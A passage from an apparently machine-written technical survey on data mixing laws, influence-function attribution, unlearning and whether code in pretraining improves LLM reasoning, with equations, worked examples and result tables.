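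The formula is more useful than the best mixture for measuring how much each domain contributes. With a good formula, a researcher can set the share of code to zero, choose any replacement and calculate the predicted change without training another model.

### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, tried several equations and settled on this one:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ).

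Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from domain i, and r₁ to rₘ are the shares of the m training domains. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove. Each coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how training on domain j affects loss on domain i, and a negative value means it lowers that loss.

In one test, Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages. They fitted the equation to 24 of the mixtures and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105.

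The replacement problem shows up in the algebra. Because the shares add up to 1, adding the same number a to every coefficient multiplies the exponential by eᵃ, and a smaller kᵢ cancels this exactly. The predictions don't change, so no amount of data can fix the coefficients themselves, only the differences between them. Moving a share δ of the corpus from domain k to domain j multiplies the reducible loss (the part above cᵢ) by

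exp(δ · (tᵢⱼ − tᵢₖ)).

In the earlier example, suppose the coefficients for some held-out text are −2 for code, −3 for mathematics and 0 for other text. Removing code and scaling up the rest multiplies the reducible loss by exp(0.2 × 2 − 0.025 × 3) = exp(0.325) ≈ 1.38. If only other text replaces the code, the factor is exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49. Code appears to matter more in the second case because the replacement includes no additional mathematics, which would lower the loss.

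Ye and colleagues also fitted the law to five broad domains of the Pile, a public training corpus. Most interactions between domains were close to zero, so a domain's loss depended mainly on its own share of the mixture. But training on dialogue lowered loss on internet text, and training on "symbolic" text (code and mathematics) raised it on prose. These are only effects on loss.

The equation holds for one model size and one length of training. To reach larger scales, Ye and colleagues trained models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures. They used one standard scaling law to extrapolate each run to more training steps and another to extrapolate to a larger model, then fitted the mixture law to the extrapolated losses. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture needed only 73% of the steps to match the final loss of a model trained on the default mixture.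 By the end of its 100 billion tokens, it had reached a loss that would have taken 48% more steps on the default mixture. Its loss was also lower than that of models trained on DoReMi's mixtures.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Aioli* that no existing mixing method consistently beat sampling equally from every group of data. The form of the equation doesn't seem to be the problem, since the exponential law had an average R² of 0.991 across six data settings, meaning that it accounted for about 99% of the variation in loss. A formula can evidently fit well and still lead to a disappointing mixture, for instance if the training runs used to fit it are too few or too short.

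### RegMix and the ranking of mixtures

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, treated the second step as an ordinary regression problem. Their simpler version is linear:

y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ωₙxₙ + ε,

where y is the score, x₁ to xₙ are the domain shares and ε is noise. The other version uses LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees and can pick up curves and interactions. They trained 512 tiny models on a billion tokens each, using 17 domains of the Pile, and tried to predict loss on web pages. Scoring a million hypothetical mixtures then took less than ten seconds, and they averaged the best 100 into one.

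The method relies on what Liu and colleagues call rank invariance, meaning that if mixture A beats mixture B for small models, it will also do so for large ones. They checked this on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on new mixtures for 25 times as long as the small models. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for the linear version.

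This is good evidence for choosing a mixture but weaker evidence of how much a domain contributes. If removing dialogue lowers a small model's score by one point and a large model's by ten, the two mixtures rank the same at both sizes, but dialogue contributes ten times as much to the large model's score.

On 14 tests, mostly of reading and common sense, a model trained on the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3%, compared with 46.8% for DoReMi's mixture and 45.1% for the one the Pile's creators chose. RegMix used about a tenth of the computing that DoReMi needed to find its mixture. But a model trained only on web pages, which required no search for a mixture, also averaged 46.8%.

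One of the tests, Social IQA, has questions about people's motives and reactions, each with three possible answers. Scores across the 64 models ranged from 32.4% to 33.9%, compared with a 14.6-point range on Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. All 64 models were close to guessing on Social IQA, so the narrow range isn't evidence that the mixture hardly affects social reasoning.

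The individual coefficients need similar care. In the linear version, PhilPapers, a small collection of philosophy papers, appeared to help with every other domain. Liu and colleagues present this as a surprising result that intuition would have missed, but it may be an artefact of their trial mixtures. They centred the mixtures on the amount of text available, so a small domain rarely got a large share, and its coefficient depends on a narrow range of shares.

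### Adding model size and training length

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mixture, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D into one equation. Their additive law (unrelated to the additive design) is

L = E + 1/(Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where hᵢ is the share of domain i and the other letters are constants to fit. The mixture has its own term, so the predicted cost of removing code is the same for a model of any size. Their joint law replaces the constants A and B with functions of the mixture,

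A(h) = (Σ aᵢhᵢ)^p and B(h) = (Σ bᵢhᵢ)^q,

which lets the effect of a domain grow or shrink with scale.

They fitted both laws on models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion, trained on new mixtures. The average errors, as a percentage of the loss, were:

| Held-out text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.31 | 0.34 |
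| Stack Exchange | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Common Crawl | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Books | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| GitHub | 1.17 | 2.51 |
| arXiv | 2.09 | 1.62 |
| Wikipedia | 4.45 | 2.09 |

The joint law always fits the small models at least as well as the additive law, because the additive law is a special case of it. On the large models, the joint law's error was higher for five of the seven kinds of text but slightly lower on average (1.30% against 1.39%). An error of 2.5% on a loss of 2 is 0.05, which could easily be more than the effect of removing a minor domain.

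About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the law for four domains, and about 20 for six or eight. Together, the small runs still used roughly four times as much compute as one 7-billion-parameter run on 150 billion tokens. The method saves much more compute for developers who train on trillions of tokens.

Shukor and colleagues then trained four 7-billion-parameter models, each on a different mixture. The mixture that minimised predicted loss on OpenHermes, a set of instructions and responses, led to a score of 37% on the MMLU exam. The mixture that minimised average loss over the training domains led to 32%, equal shares to 30%, and the corpus's default mixture to 25%, the score expected from guessing. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the model trained on the default mixture scored highest, with 43% against 40% for the other three. The choice of target text therefore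 affects performance, and the best mixture for one test isn't the best for all.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a reason why domains affect each other at all. In their account, domains share common skills such as basic grammar but have separate rare ones, and a model has room for only so many. Leaving the shared skills aside, training divides the capacity N among domains so as to minimise

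Σ hᵢcᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ), with Σ xᵢ ≤ N,

where xᵢ is the capacity that goes to domain i, and cᵢ and bᵢ describe how hard its skills are. If two domains are equally hard and b is 1, capacity goes in proportion to the square root of the share. A domain with 20% of the text then gets a third of the capacity, and raising its share takes capacity away from the other. A second effect depends on practice: a skill that the model has room for still needs enough examples, so harder domains deserve more text. Dai and Zheng report lower errors than earlier laws with fewer constants to fit.

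On this account, a domain's contribution should change with model size, because a larger model has more capacity and so faces less of a trade-off between domains. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) found in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* that as model size grew, the best share of "knowledge" text rose and the best shares of code and mathematics fell. Extrapolating from a small model could therefore overestimate how much code a large one needs.

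Li and colleagues also added a step from loss to benchmark accuracy. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the losses on many held-out texts:

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + … + kₙLₙ + B)).

The S shape allows for a minimum score, which small models get by guessing, and a maximum. An accurate fit took more than 200 sets of held-out text, but using them takes little extra compute because every saved checkpoint of a run supplies another data point. Li and colleagues fitted their law on models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested the resulting mixture on one with 55 billion, of which about 1.2 billion are active for any token. The mixture averaged 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a mixture from Shukor and colleagues' law and 49.6% for the best mixture designed by hand. Most of the gain over the hand-designed mixture came from mathematics and programming.

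### How small, how many and how often

The methods so far differ in basic settings, such as the size of the small models. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested these choices one at a time while developing the mixture for Olmo 3. They mostly used 24 web topics, and checked the results on billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

The measure was bits per byte, which is the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. It works even for models too weak to produce the answer. For example, a model that gives the correct program a probability of one in a million and a model that gives it one in a billion both fail the test, but the first has a better score in bits per byte.

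Proxy models with 15 million parameters or more gave mixture rankings similar to those from the billion-parameter models, with correlations of at least about 0.89. For models with one million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. RegMix's success with "1M" proxy models is consistent with this, because Chen and colleagues found in the public RegMix code that those models have closer to 15 million parameters.

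The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, whereas some earlier work had assumed it grows with the square of that number. The recommended minimum for m domains is 3(m + 1) runs, which is 75 for 24 topics.

The best formula depended on the number of runs. With 25 runs, a power law called BiMix predicted best, and with 75 or more, a version of the exponential law did. LightGBM needed more than 118 runs to fit well. This may explain why each new method seemed to beat the others in its own paper. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, sums up the finding by saying that the formulas all perform similarly with enough computing.

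Fitting a separate formula for each task gave predictions that correlated more closely with actual results (0.98) than fitting one formula to the average (0.87). A researcher interested in one skill would want separate formulas anyway, since the same domain can help with programming and hurt general knowledge.

Trial mixtures that left out some domains entirely gave better results for web topics, but mixtures that included some of every domain gave better results for whole sources, such as code or academic papers. This is a problem for using a law in place of an ablation, because if every trial mixture contains some code, a prediction for a model trained without code is an extrapolation.

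Limits on repetition changed the recommended mixture a great deal. If code is 5% of the available text and a formula recommends 40%, training on as many tokens as there are in the corpus means reading all the code eight times. Chen and colleagues therefore require

share of domain j ≤ k × (tokens available in j) / (total training tokens),

where k is the number of repeats allowed. As they relaxed k from 2 upwards, the share of software development rose steadily and the share of literature fell. Literature had apparently been filling space that better but scarcer text could not. A domain's share in a well-tuned mixture is therefore a poor measure of its contribution.

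### Direct effects and interactions

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, built a law from models that already existed. They collected 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, sorted their training text into eight domains, and compared results on 11 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the law is

L = L∞ + A/N^α + (B/D^β) · Πₖ (uₖD)^(−γₖuₖ),

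where uₖ is the share of domain k and L∞ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. A positive γₖ means that tokens from domain k lower the loss on this benchmark faster than the benchmark's baseline rate.

A second version adds interactions between domains. When two domains occur together, the corpus behaves as if it had more or fewer tokens than it does. The size of this difference depends on the scarcer domain and is zero if either is missing.

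Including direct effects made the predictions for programming much more accurate. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, a law with only model size and token count had an R² of 0.41, while the new law reached 0.92. Including interactions raised the median R² over all benchmarks only from 0.906 to 0.912. The largest interactions were positive, between code and scientific text and between code and mathematics. The clearest negative interaction was between mathematics and books.

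Unlike substitutes, domains that reinforce each other would make ablations overstate their combined contribution. Suppose that code alone adds 3 points, mathematics alone adds 3, and the two together add 10. Removing either one then lowers the score by 7 points, so the two measured contributions add up to 14, though removing both lowers the score by only 10.

Hamidieh and colleagues' coefficients may not measure how much each domain contributes. For HumanEval, the coefficient for mathematics (1.34) is much larger than the one for code (0.47), but mathematics is unlikely to improve Python programming more than code does. More likely, corpora with more mathematics also tend to differ in other ways that affect the score. Hamidieh and colleagues describe the estimates as associations and warn that the mixtures of the public models vary along only a few dimensions.

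They checked the direct effects by training models with 30 and 150 million parameters on the mixtures those effects predicted to be best and worst. The "best" mixture beat the "worst" in all six comparisons. The predictions held up less well against a balanced mixture. At 30 million parameters, it beat the mixture predicted to be best for following instructions, and at 150 million it did worse than the mixture predicted to be worst for school mathematics. The check didn't test the interactions, so the evidence for those is still only observational.

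### The scores that existing laws predict

| Source | What the law predicts | Largest model in the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Loss on held-out text | 1 billion parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | Loss on held-out web pages | 7 billion |
| Shukor and colleagues | Loss on seven text domains and an instruction dataset | 7 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Loss on correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering | 1 billion |
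| Li and colleagues | Accuracy on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 55 billion (1.2 billion active) |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Transformed scores on 11 benchmarks, including reading, code and following instructions | 150 million |

None of these laws predicts situational awareness, theory of mind, skill at deception or success at using tools over many steps. The test closest to an agent's task is probably IFEval, which measures instruction following. It showed by far the smallest gap between the best and worst mixtures of the three tests Hamidieh and colleagues tried.

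Fitting a law to agent scores would be difficult because the small proxy models would all score zero. One could instead measure bits per byte on recordings of successful agents. Routine tokens would dominate that average, as they do in other held-out losses, so it would help to average over only the tokens where the agent makes a decision.

The researchers would also have to show that the score is steady enough. Heineman describes a useful check that divides the spread of scores between models by how much one model's score varies between checkpoints near the end of training. Benchmarks with a high ratio tend to produce similar rankings at small and large model sizes. For situational awareness, the ratio among small models may well be low, since early models mostly scored at chance. To limit such a skill with a mixture law, researchers would first need proxy models large enough to have some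 of it.

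## Tracing a capability back to training documents

Data attribution needs only one finished model, rather than the many training runs that a mixture law requires. It estimates how much each training document affected the model's answer to a particular question, and a researcher can then average these estimates over a domain. Most of these methods are based on the influence function, an idea from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. A cruder alternative is unlearning, in which the researcher damages a finished model's knowledge of a domain and measures which abilities get worse.

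### The influence function

The exact effect of a document is the difference between the trained model and one trained without it. An influence function estimates this difference from how the model would change if the document were given slightly more or less weight in training.

The calculation starts with gradients. A document's gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, giving the rate at which the loss on that document changes as the parameter increases. A test question's gradient is calculated the same way from the loss on its answer.

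Suppose that training on N documents has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss J. At the minimum, the documents' gradients cancel out, so ∇J = 0. Now give document z a small extra weight ε. The new best parameters satisfy

∇J(θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ) = 0,

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + g_z = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z is the document's gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H measures curvature, or how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

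Each document starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N, which shifts the parameters by H⁻¹g_z / N. Multiplying this shift by the question's gradient, g_q, gives the predicted effect on the question:

rise in the question's loss from removing z ≈ (1/N) · g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

The part after 1/N is the influence score. A positive score means the document helped the model answer the question, and a negative score means it made the model worse at answering it.

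For example, a model might have two parameters and 1,000 training documents. The question's gradient is (2, 1). The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them, so applying H⁻¹ divides a gradient's first component by 4 and its second by 0.5.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Product with the question's gradient, ignoring curvature | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
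| Influence score | 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 | 1 × 2/0.5 = 4 |
| Predicted rise in loss from removing it | 0.0015 | 0.004 |

Document B has more effect than document A, although A has the larger gradient and looks three times as important when curvature is ignored. The rest of the corpus tightly constrains the first parameter, so removing A hardly changes it. Few other documents constrain the second parameter, so removing B changes it more.

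### Making it work on billions of tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The simplest solution is to leave the Hessian out and compare the gradients directly, as in the third row of the table. K-FAC keeps some of the curvature. It treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's matrix as a product of two much smaller ones. EK-FAC also corrects the sizes of the curvatures, which requires another pass through the data.

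The gradients are a problem too, since each document's gradient is as long as the model's list of parameters. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced a method called TrackStar that compresses them:

1. Compute the document's gradient g_z, summed over its tokens.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, √V, which the training software has already estimated. Otherwise a few parameters with huge gradients would dominate.
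3. Multiply by a fixed random matrix P, which shrinks the list to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a stand-in for the Hessian that comes from the gradients themselves. This reduces the weight of directions that many gradients share.
5. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is then the cosine of the angle between the document's list and the question's list. The matrix R blends an estimate from training documents with one from test questions. Questions in a test tend to share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and without the second estimate, documents that resemble the template tend to score highest.

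The heavy computation happens once per document, and answering a new question only requires comparing it with the stored lists. Chang and colleagues indexed all 365 million passages of C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion parameters. The index took up 87 terabytes.

They then asked factual questions and compared TrackStar with BM25, an ordinary search method that matches words. BM25 found a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of questions, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average and BM25's by 0.83%. The passages that most affect an answer often don't state it. Some only mention one of the names involved, or make a common answer such as "English" more likely in general. As models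 grew, the passages that affected an answer overlapped more with those that stated it.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source library for running these methods, released with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The library includes K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar, along with two methods that also use information from earlier in training. It can also handle agentic tasks, where an outcome such as booking the right flight doesn't provide the loss gradient that influence functions need. The model makes several attempts at the task, a judge scores each one, and the library uses the scores to compute a gradient with a formula from reinforcement learning.

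### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of this kind on reasoning, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They examined two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data. Scoring all of that data for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) and ranked them with EK-FAC.

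Each model got 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic and calculated the slope of a line between two points. The larger one calculated slopes and solved linear equations. The models got these tasks right at least 80% of the time. For the mathematical questions, the loss covered the whole worked solution as well as the final answer.

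The main finding is that documents' scores were correlated across slope questions with different numbers, so a document that helped with one tended to help with the others. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording explained the result, the researchers wrote control questions that looked like the slope questions but needed no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation either. They concluded that the models had learned procedures from the documents. Some of the correlation did seem to come from the formatting of the steps.

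The most influential documents fit this account. The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The researchers found steps of the solution in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope did rank highly, appearing in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

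Individual documents also had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer, and their total influence varied less across the reasoning questions. This suggests that the models drew on a broader set of documents when reasoning.

Code was overrepresented among the documents that did most to make solutions to reasoning problems more likely. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that the researchers counted as a code source, appeared there about ten times as often as in the pretraining data, and other code about twice as often. But the same sources were also overrepresented among the documents that did most to make the solutions less likely, so the counts don't show whether code's net effect was positive.

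Documents that helped with one task, such as calculating slopes, didn't generally help with another, such as arithmetic, so the study is weak evidence for a general reasoning skill that would carry over to planning. Another possible explanation for the results is that the models depend on rare documents missing from the random sample of 2.5 billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, since the top documents were clearly relevant. It would be harder to dismiss for a skill that depends on a few unusual texts, such as knowing how AI developers test models.

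### Unlearning as a causal check

An influence score is a prediction about a model that nobody has trained, and unlearning can check it by changing an actual model. Unlearning usually reverses training by adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on a text. If a domain supports a skill, unlearning the domain should lower scores on tests of that skill. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check TrackStar's results on Olmo 3.

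Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, used unlearning alone to compare 48 sets of text, including books, Wikipedia, 15 programming languages and solutions to 17 kinds of algorithm problem. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn each set separately and tested each resulting model on 31 benchmarks. To protect the model's other knowledge, they paused whenever its predictions on other text got worse and retrained it on that text until its predictions recovered. They stopped unlearning a set once the model predicted that text as badly as the original model predicted the same text cut up and shuffled.

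| Ability | Text whose unlearning did the most damage |
|---|---|
| Understanding text | Programming languages, books, arXiv, web pages |
| Drawing inferences from text | Commonsense text, code, algorithm problems, mathematics |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematical text and code, especially algorithm problems |
| Writing code | Algorithm problems, more than particular programming languages |
| Handling long texts | GitHub, Wikipedia, books, popular StackExchange answers |

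Unlearning books had the broadest effect, doing more damage than average to 16 abilities, compared with 14 each for GitHub and Shell, a language for typing commands to a computer. Unlearning code made the model safer on the benchmarks, which Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute to code's lack of emotional content.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the pattern of damage between sets. The patterns for economics, quantitative finance and statistics papers had correlations above 0.95, and they suggest that such sets can largely replace one another. But the model may instead need both sets, so testing whether two sets are substitutes requires removing them together, as with ablations.

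Unlearning also worsens performance on text outside the target. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned Wikipedia's mathematics articles, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 5.60 to 28.14 on those articles, from 5.48 to 10.64 on physics articles, and from 5.47 to 7.75 on chemistry articles. It rose about 15% on psychology articles, from 6.15 to 7.05, although they describe psychology as unaffected. They take the overall pattern as a sign of precision, since physics is closer to mathematics than law or linguistics is. But it could equally be a side effect of the method. A model that had never seen the mathematics articles might be just as good at physics, and only retraining without them would show whether it is.

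The stopping rule probably also causes unlearning to remove more than leaving the mathematics articles out of training would have. Unlearning continues until the model predicts the articles no better than shuffled text, but a model trained without them would still know English grammar, so it should predict a real article much better than a shuffled one.

Unlearning can also remove too little. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which apparently erased behaviour returned after further training on unrelated facts. A low score after unlearning therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the skill, which is a serious weakness when the goal is to keep a dangerous skill out of a model. The paper recommends using unlearning only to screen domains for later retraining experiments.

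### Tests with known answers

The influence function's derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but developers stop training language models before that point. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the usual fixes alter what the score estimates. Even the exact effect of removing one document varies with the random choices in a training run. Experiments with known answers are therefore a better guide to these methods than the theory.

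Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the questions that only the full model got right, and checked whether the influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. With the best method for each construction, 86% of the top ten sentences came from the removed set for constructions like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the share was at most 35%.

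Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". This makes it harder to remove a skill by removing its most obvious sources. The facts were even harder to remove. Filtering out the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, from about 19% in one corpus and 20% in another.

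Attribution scores also become less reliable when many documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that only their own documents could be the source. They found that when each fact appeared in one document, the attribution method TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources and another method, EK-FAC, recovered 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's recovery rate to almost zero.

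Yu and colleagues traced much of this to how the scores treat individual tokens. In the usual loss, a token's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the token for that fact has only a hundredth of the weight it would have without this factor. Averaging over the whole document weakens the signal further. Yu and colleagues removed the factor of 1 − p and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For one simple gradient method, this raised recovery from 1% to 100%. The standard methods may therefore find only a weak link between a skill the model has mastered and the documents it learned the skill from, even if the skill depends heavily on those documents.

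The number of candidate documents also matters. Chang and colleagues used TRAK to search for the sources of facts. It scored 0.401 among 300 candidates and 0.001 among 19.6 million sentences, on a scale where 1 means that a correct source always ranks first. Good results on a small sample of documents may therefore not carry over to a full corpus.

Methods that need less computing often do just as well. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simple alternatives on three practical tasks. The first was choosing pretraining data for a one-billion-parameter model. Random selection averaged 49.8 on seven tests, and gradient similarity raised the average to 50.3 but took 11 times the computing. A small classifier that identifies educational text reached 50.6 with almost no extra computing.

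The second job was finding a few toxic examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Attribution methods did fairly well until Jiao and colleagues added examples in which an assistant politely refuses a toxic request. The methods then often flagged the refusals too, whereas classifiers trained to detect harmful text were hardly affected. Tracing deception could run into a similar problem, with a story about a liar and an article on spotting lies getting similar scores.

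Attribution did better on the third task, tracing facts. After the researchers changed names in the documents so that matching words no longer identified the source, attribution methods generally beat word search. With one of the models, the best attribution method found 50% of the sources in its top 50 results, compared with 31% for BM25, a word search method.

Planted documents allow similar tests on larger models. *DataDignity* (2026) further trains models on fabricated encyclopedia articles, and includes misleading "anti-documents" that never count as a correct source. The Hugging Face user siddharthmb trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 160 million more tokens, including 8,000 documents for each of two false claims, one of which was that cakes should bake at 450°F. The model then expressed the two false claims 65% and 82.5% of the time, compared with 5% before. The added data also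 included 1,500 paraphrased questions from a school mathematics test, but these didn't improve the model's score on that test. They can therefore help identify attribution methods that wrongly credit them with the model's mathematical skill.

### From document scores to a changed mixture

To measure a domain's contribution, a researcher has to combine the scores of millions of documents. Quirke and colleagues tested how well summed scores predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia articles and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. They correlated the summed scores with the retraining results for 50 test passages.

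| Method | Information from training | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Final model, compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly perfect, but it calculates backwards through the entire training run, and Quirke and colleagues used it only for fine-tuning. TrackStar, the method best suited to a whole pretraining corpus, explains about 4% of the variation. Averaging over thousands of documents and questions should remove some of the noise in its scores, but not errors that affect a whole domain in the same way. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues found that scaling every gradient to the same length gives extra weight to very short texts. A domain full of short posts could therefore look more useful than it is.

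Influence is also harder to estimate for a domain than for a random subset, because a domain's documents resemble one another. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) examined large, coherent groups in smaller models and found that the predicted effects correlated with the actual ones but could be far off in size.

The derivation shows why summed influence scores can't be accurate for very large groups of documents. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero, so their influence scores do too. Adding up the scores would therefore predict that deleting the entire corpus leaves the model's answers unchanged.

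The two-parameter example shows the error at a smaller scale. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 documents are like document B. Their summed scores predict that removing them would raise the question's loss by 100 × 0.004 = 0.40. But the question's loss is itself curved, and Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for this:

change in loss ≈ g_qᵀδ + ½ δᵀ H_q δ,

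where δ is the total shift in the parameters and H_q is the curvature of the question's loss. Removing the 100 documents shifts the second parameter by 0.4. If the curvature there is 2, the extra term is ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 0.16, so removal raises the loss by 0.56. Adding another 100 such documents lowers it by only 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24. The summed scores give 0.40 in both cases, and so miss the diminishing returns that separate a domain's average contribution from its marginal one. For a single document the extra term is negligible.

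Across six small combinations of dataset and model, Heo and colleagues' correction matched the results of retraining substantially better than plain sums did. They also used it to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it gave the best results on five of seven tests. Selection by standard influence scores did worse there than random selection, partly because it repeatedly picked near-duplicates.

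For small changes to a mixture, the scores have a firmer basis. If documents are of equal length, moving a share δ of the training data from domain k to domain j changes the question's loss by about

−δ · (average score in j − average score in k).

As with the exponential mixture law, only the difference between the two domains matters. *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used influence in this way to adjust the mixture several times during pretraining. It adds up a domain's gradients before applying the Hessian, which is faster than summing individual scores but gives exactly the same number because the formula is linear. It therefore can't capture the interactions that Wang and colleagues argue are missed by summing. The method still raised average results on nine benchmarks by 2%. Wang and colleagues also found that the domains' influence changed during training, so scores from a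 finished model may be a poor guide to which data was useful earlier.

Large cuts are much less predictable. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and others, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small model trained on a billion tokens. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity by 21%. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 and the model stayed about as fluent as before.

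## What code contributes

Code clearly teaches models to program, but it is less clear whether it also teaches them to reason in general, so that training on Python makes a model better at law exams or at planning a trip. Many developers act as if it does. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su et al., 2025) notes that code made up 17% of the training mixture for Meta's Llama 3, up from 4.5% for Llama 2, though neither is a specialist programming model. The survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025) credits code with strengthening both reasoning and planning.

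Outside researchers first suspected that code was important when OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they believed had been trained on more code than GPT-3, turned out to be better at step-by-step reasoning and at keeping track of changing situations. OpenAI had published too little about the training data for anyone to check, so researchers started training their own models to test this.

### The early experiments

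*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters each. One was PanGu, an existing model trained on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text. The researchers trained the other on 100 gigabytes of similar text plus 50 gigabytes of Python.

| Test | Text only | Text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Logic exam | 36.4% | 40.9% |
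| Chinese law exam | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| School science | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 36.1% |

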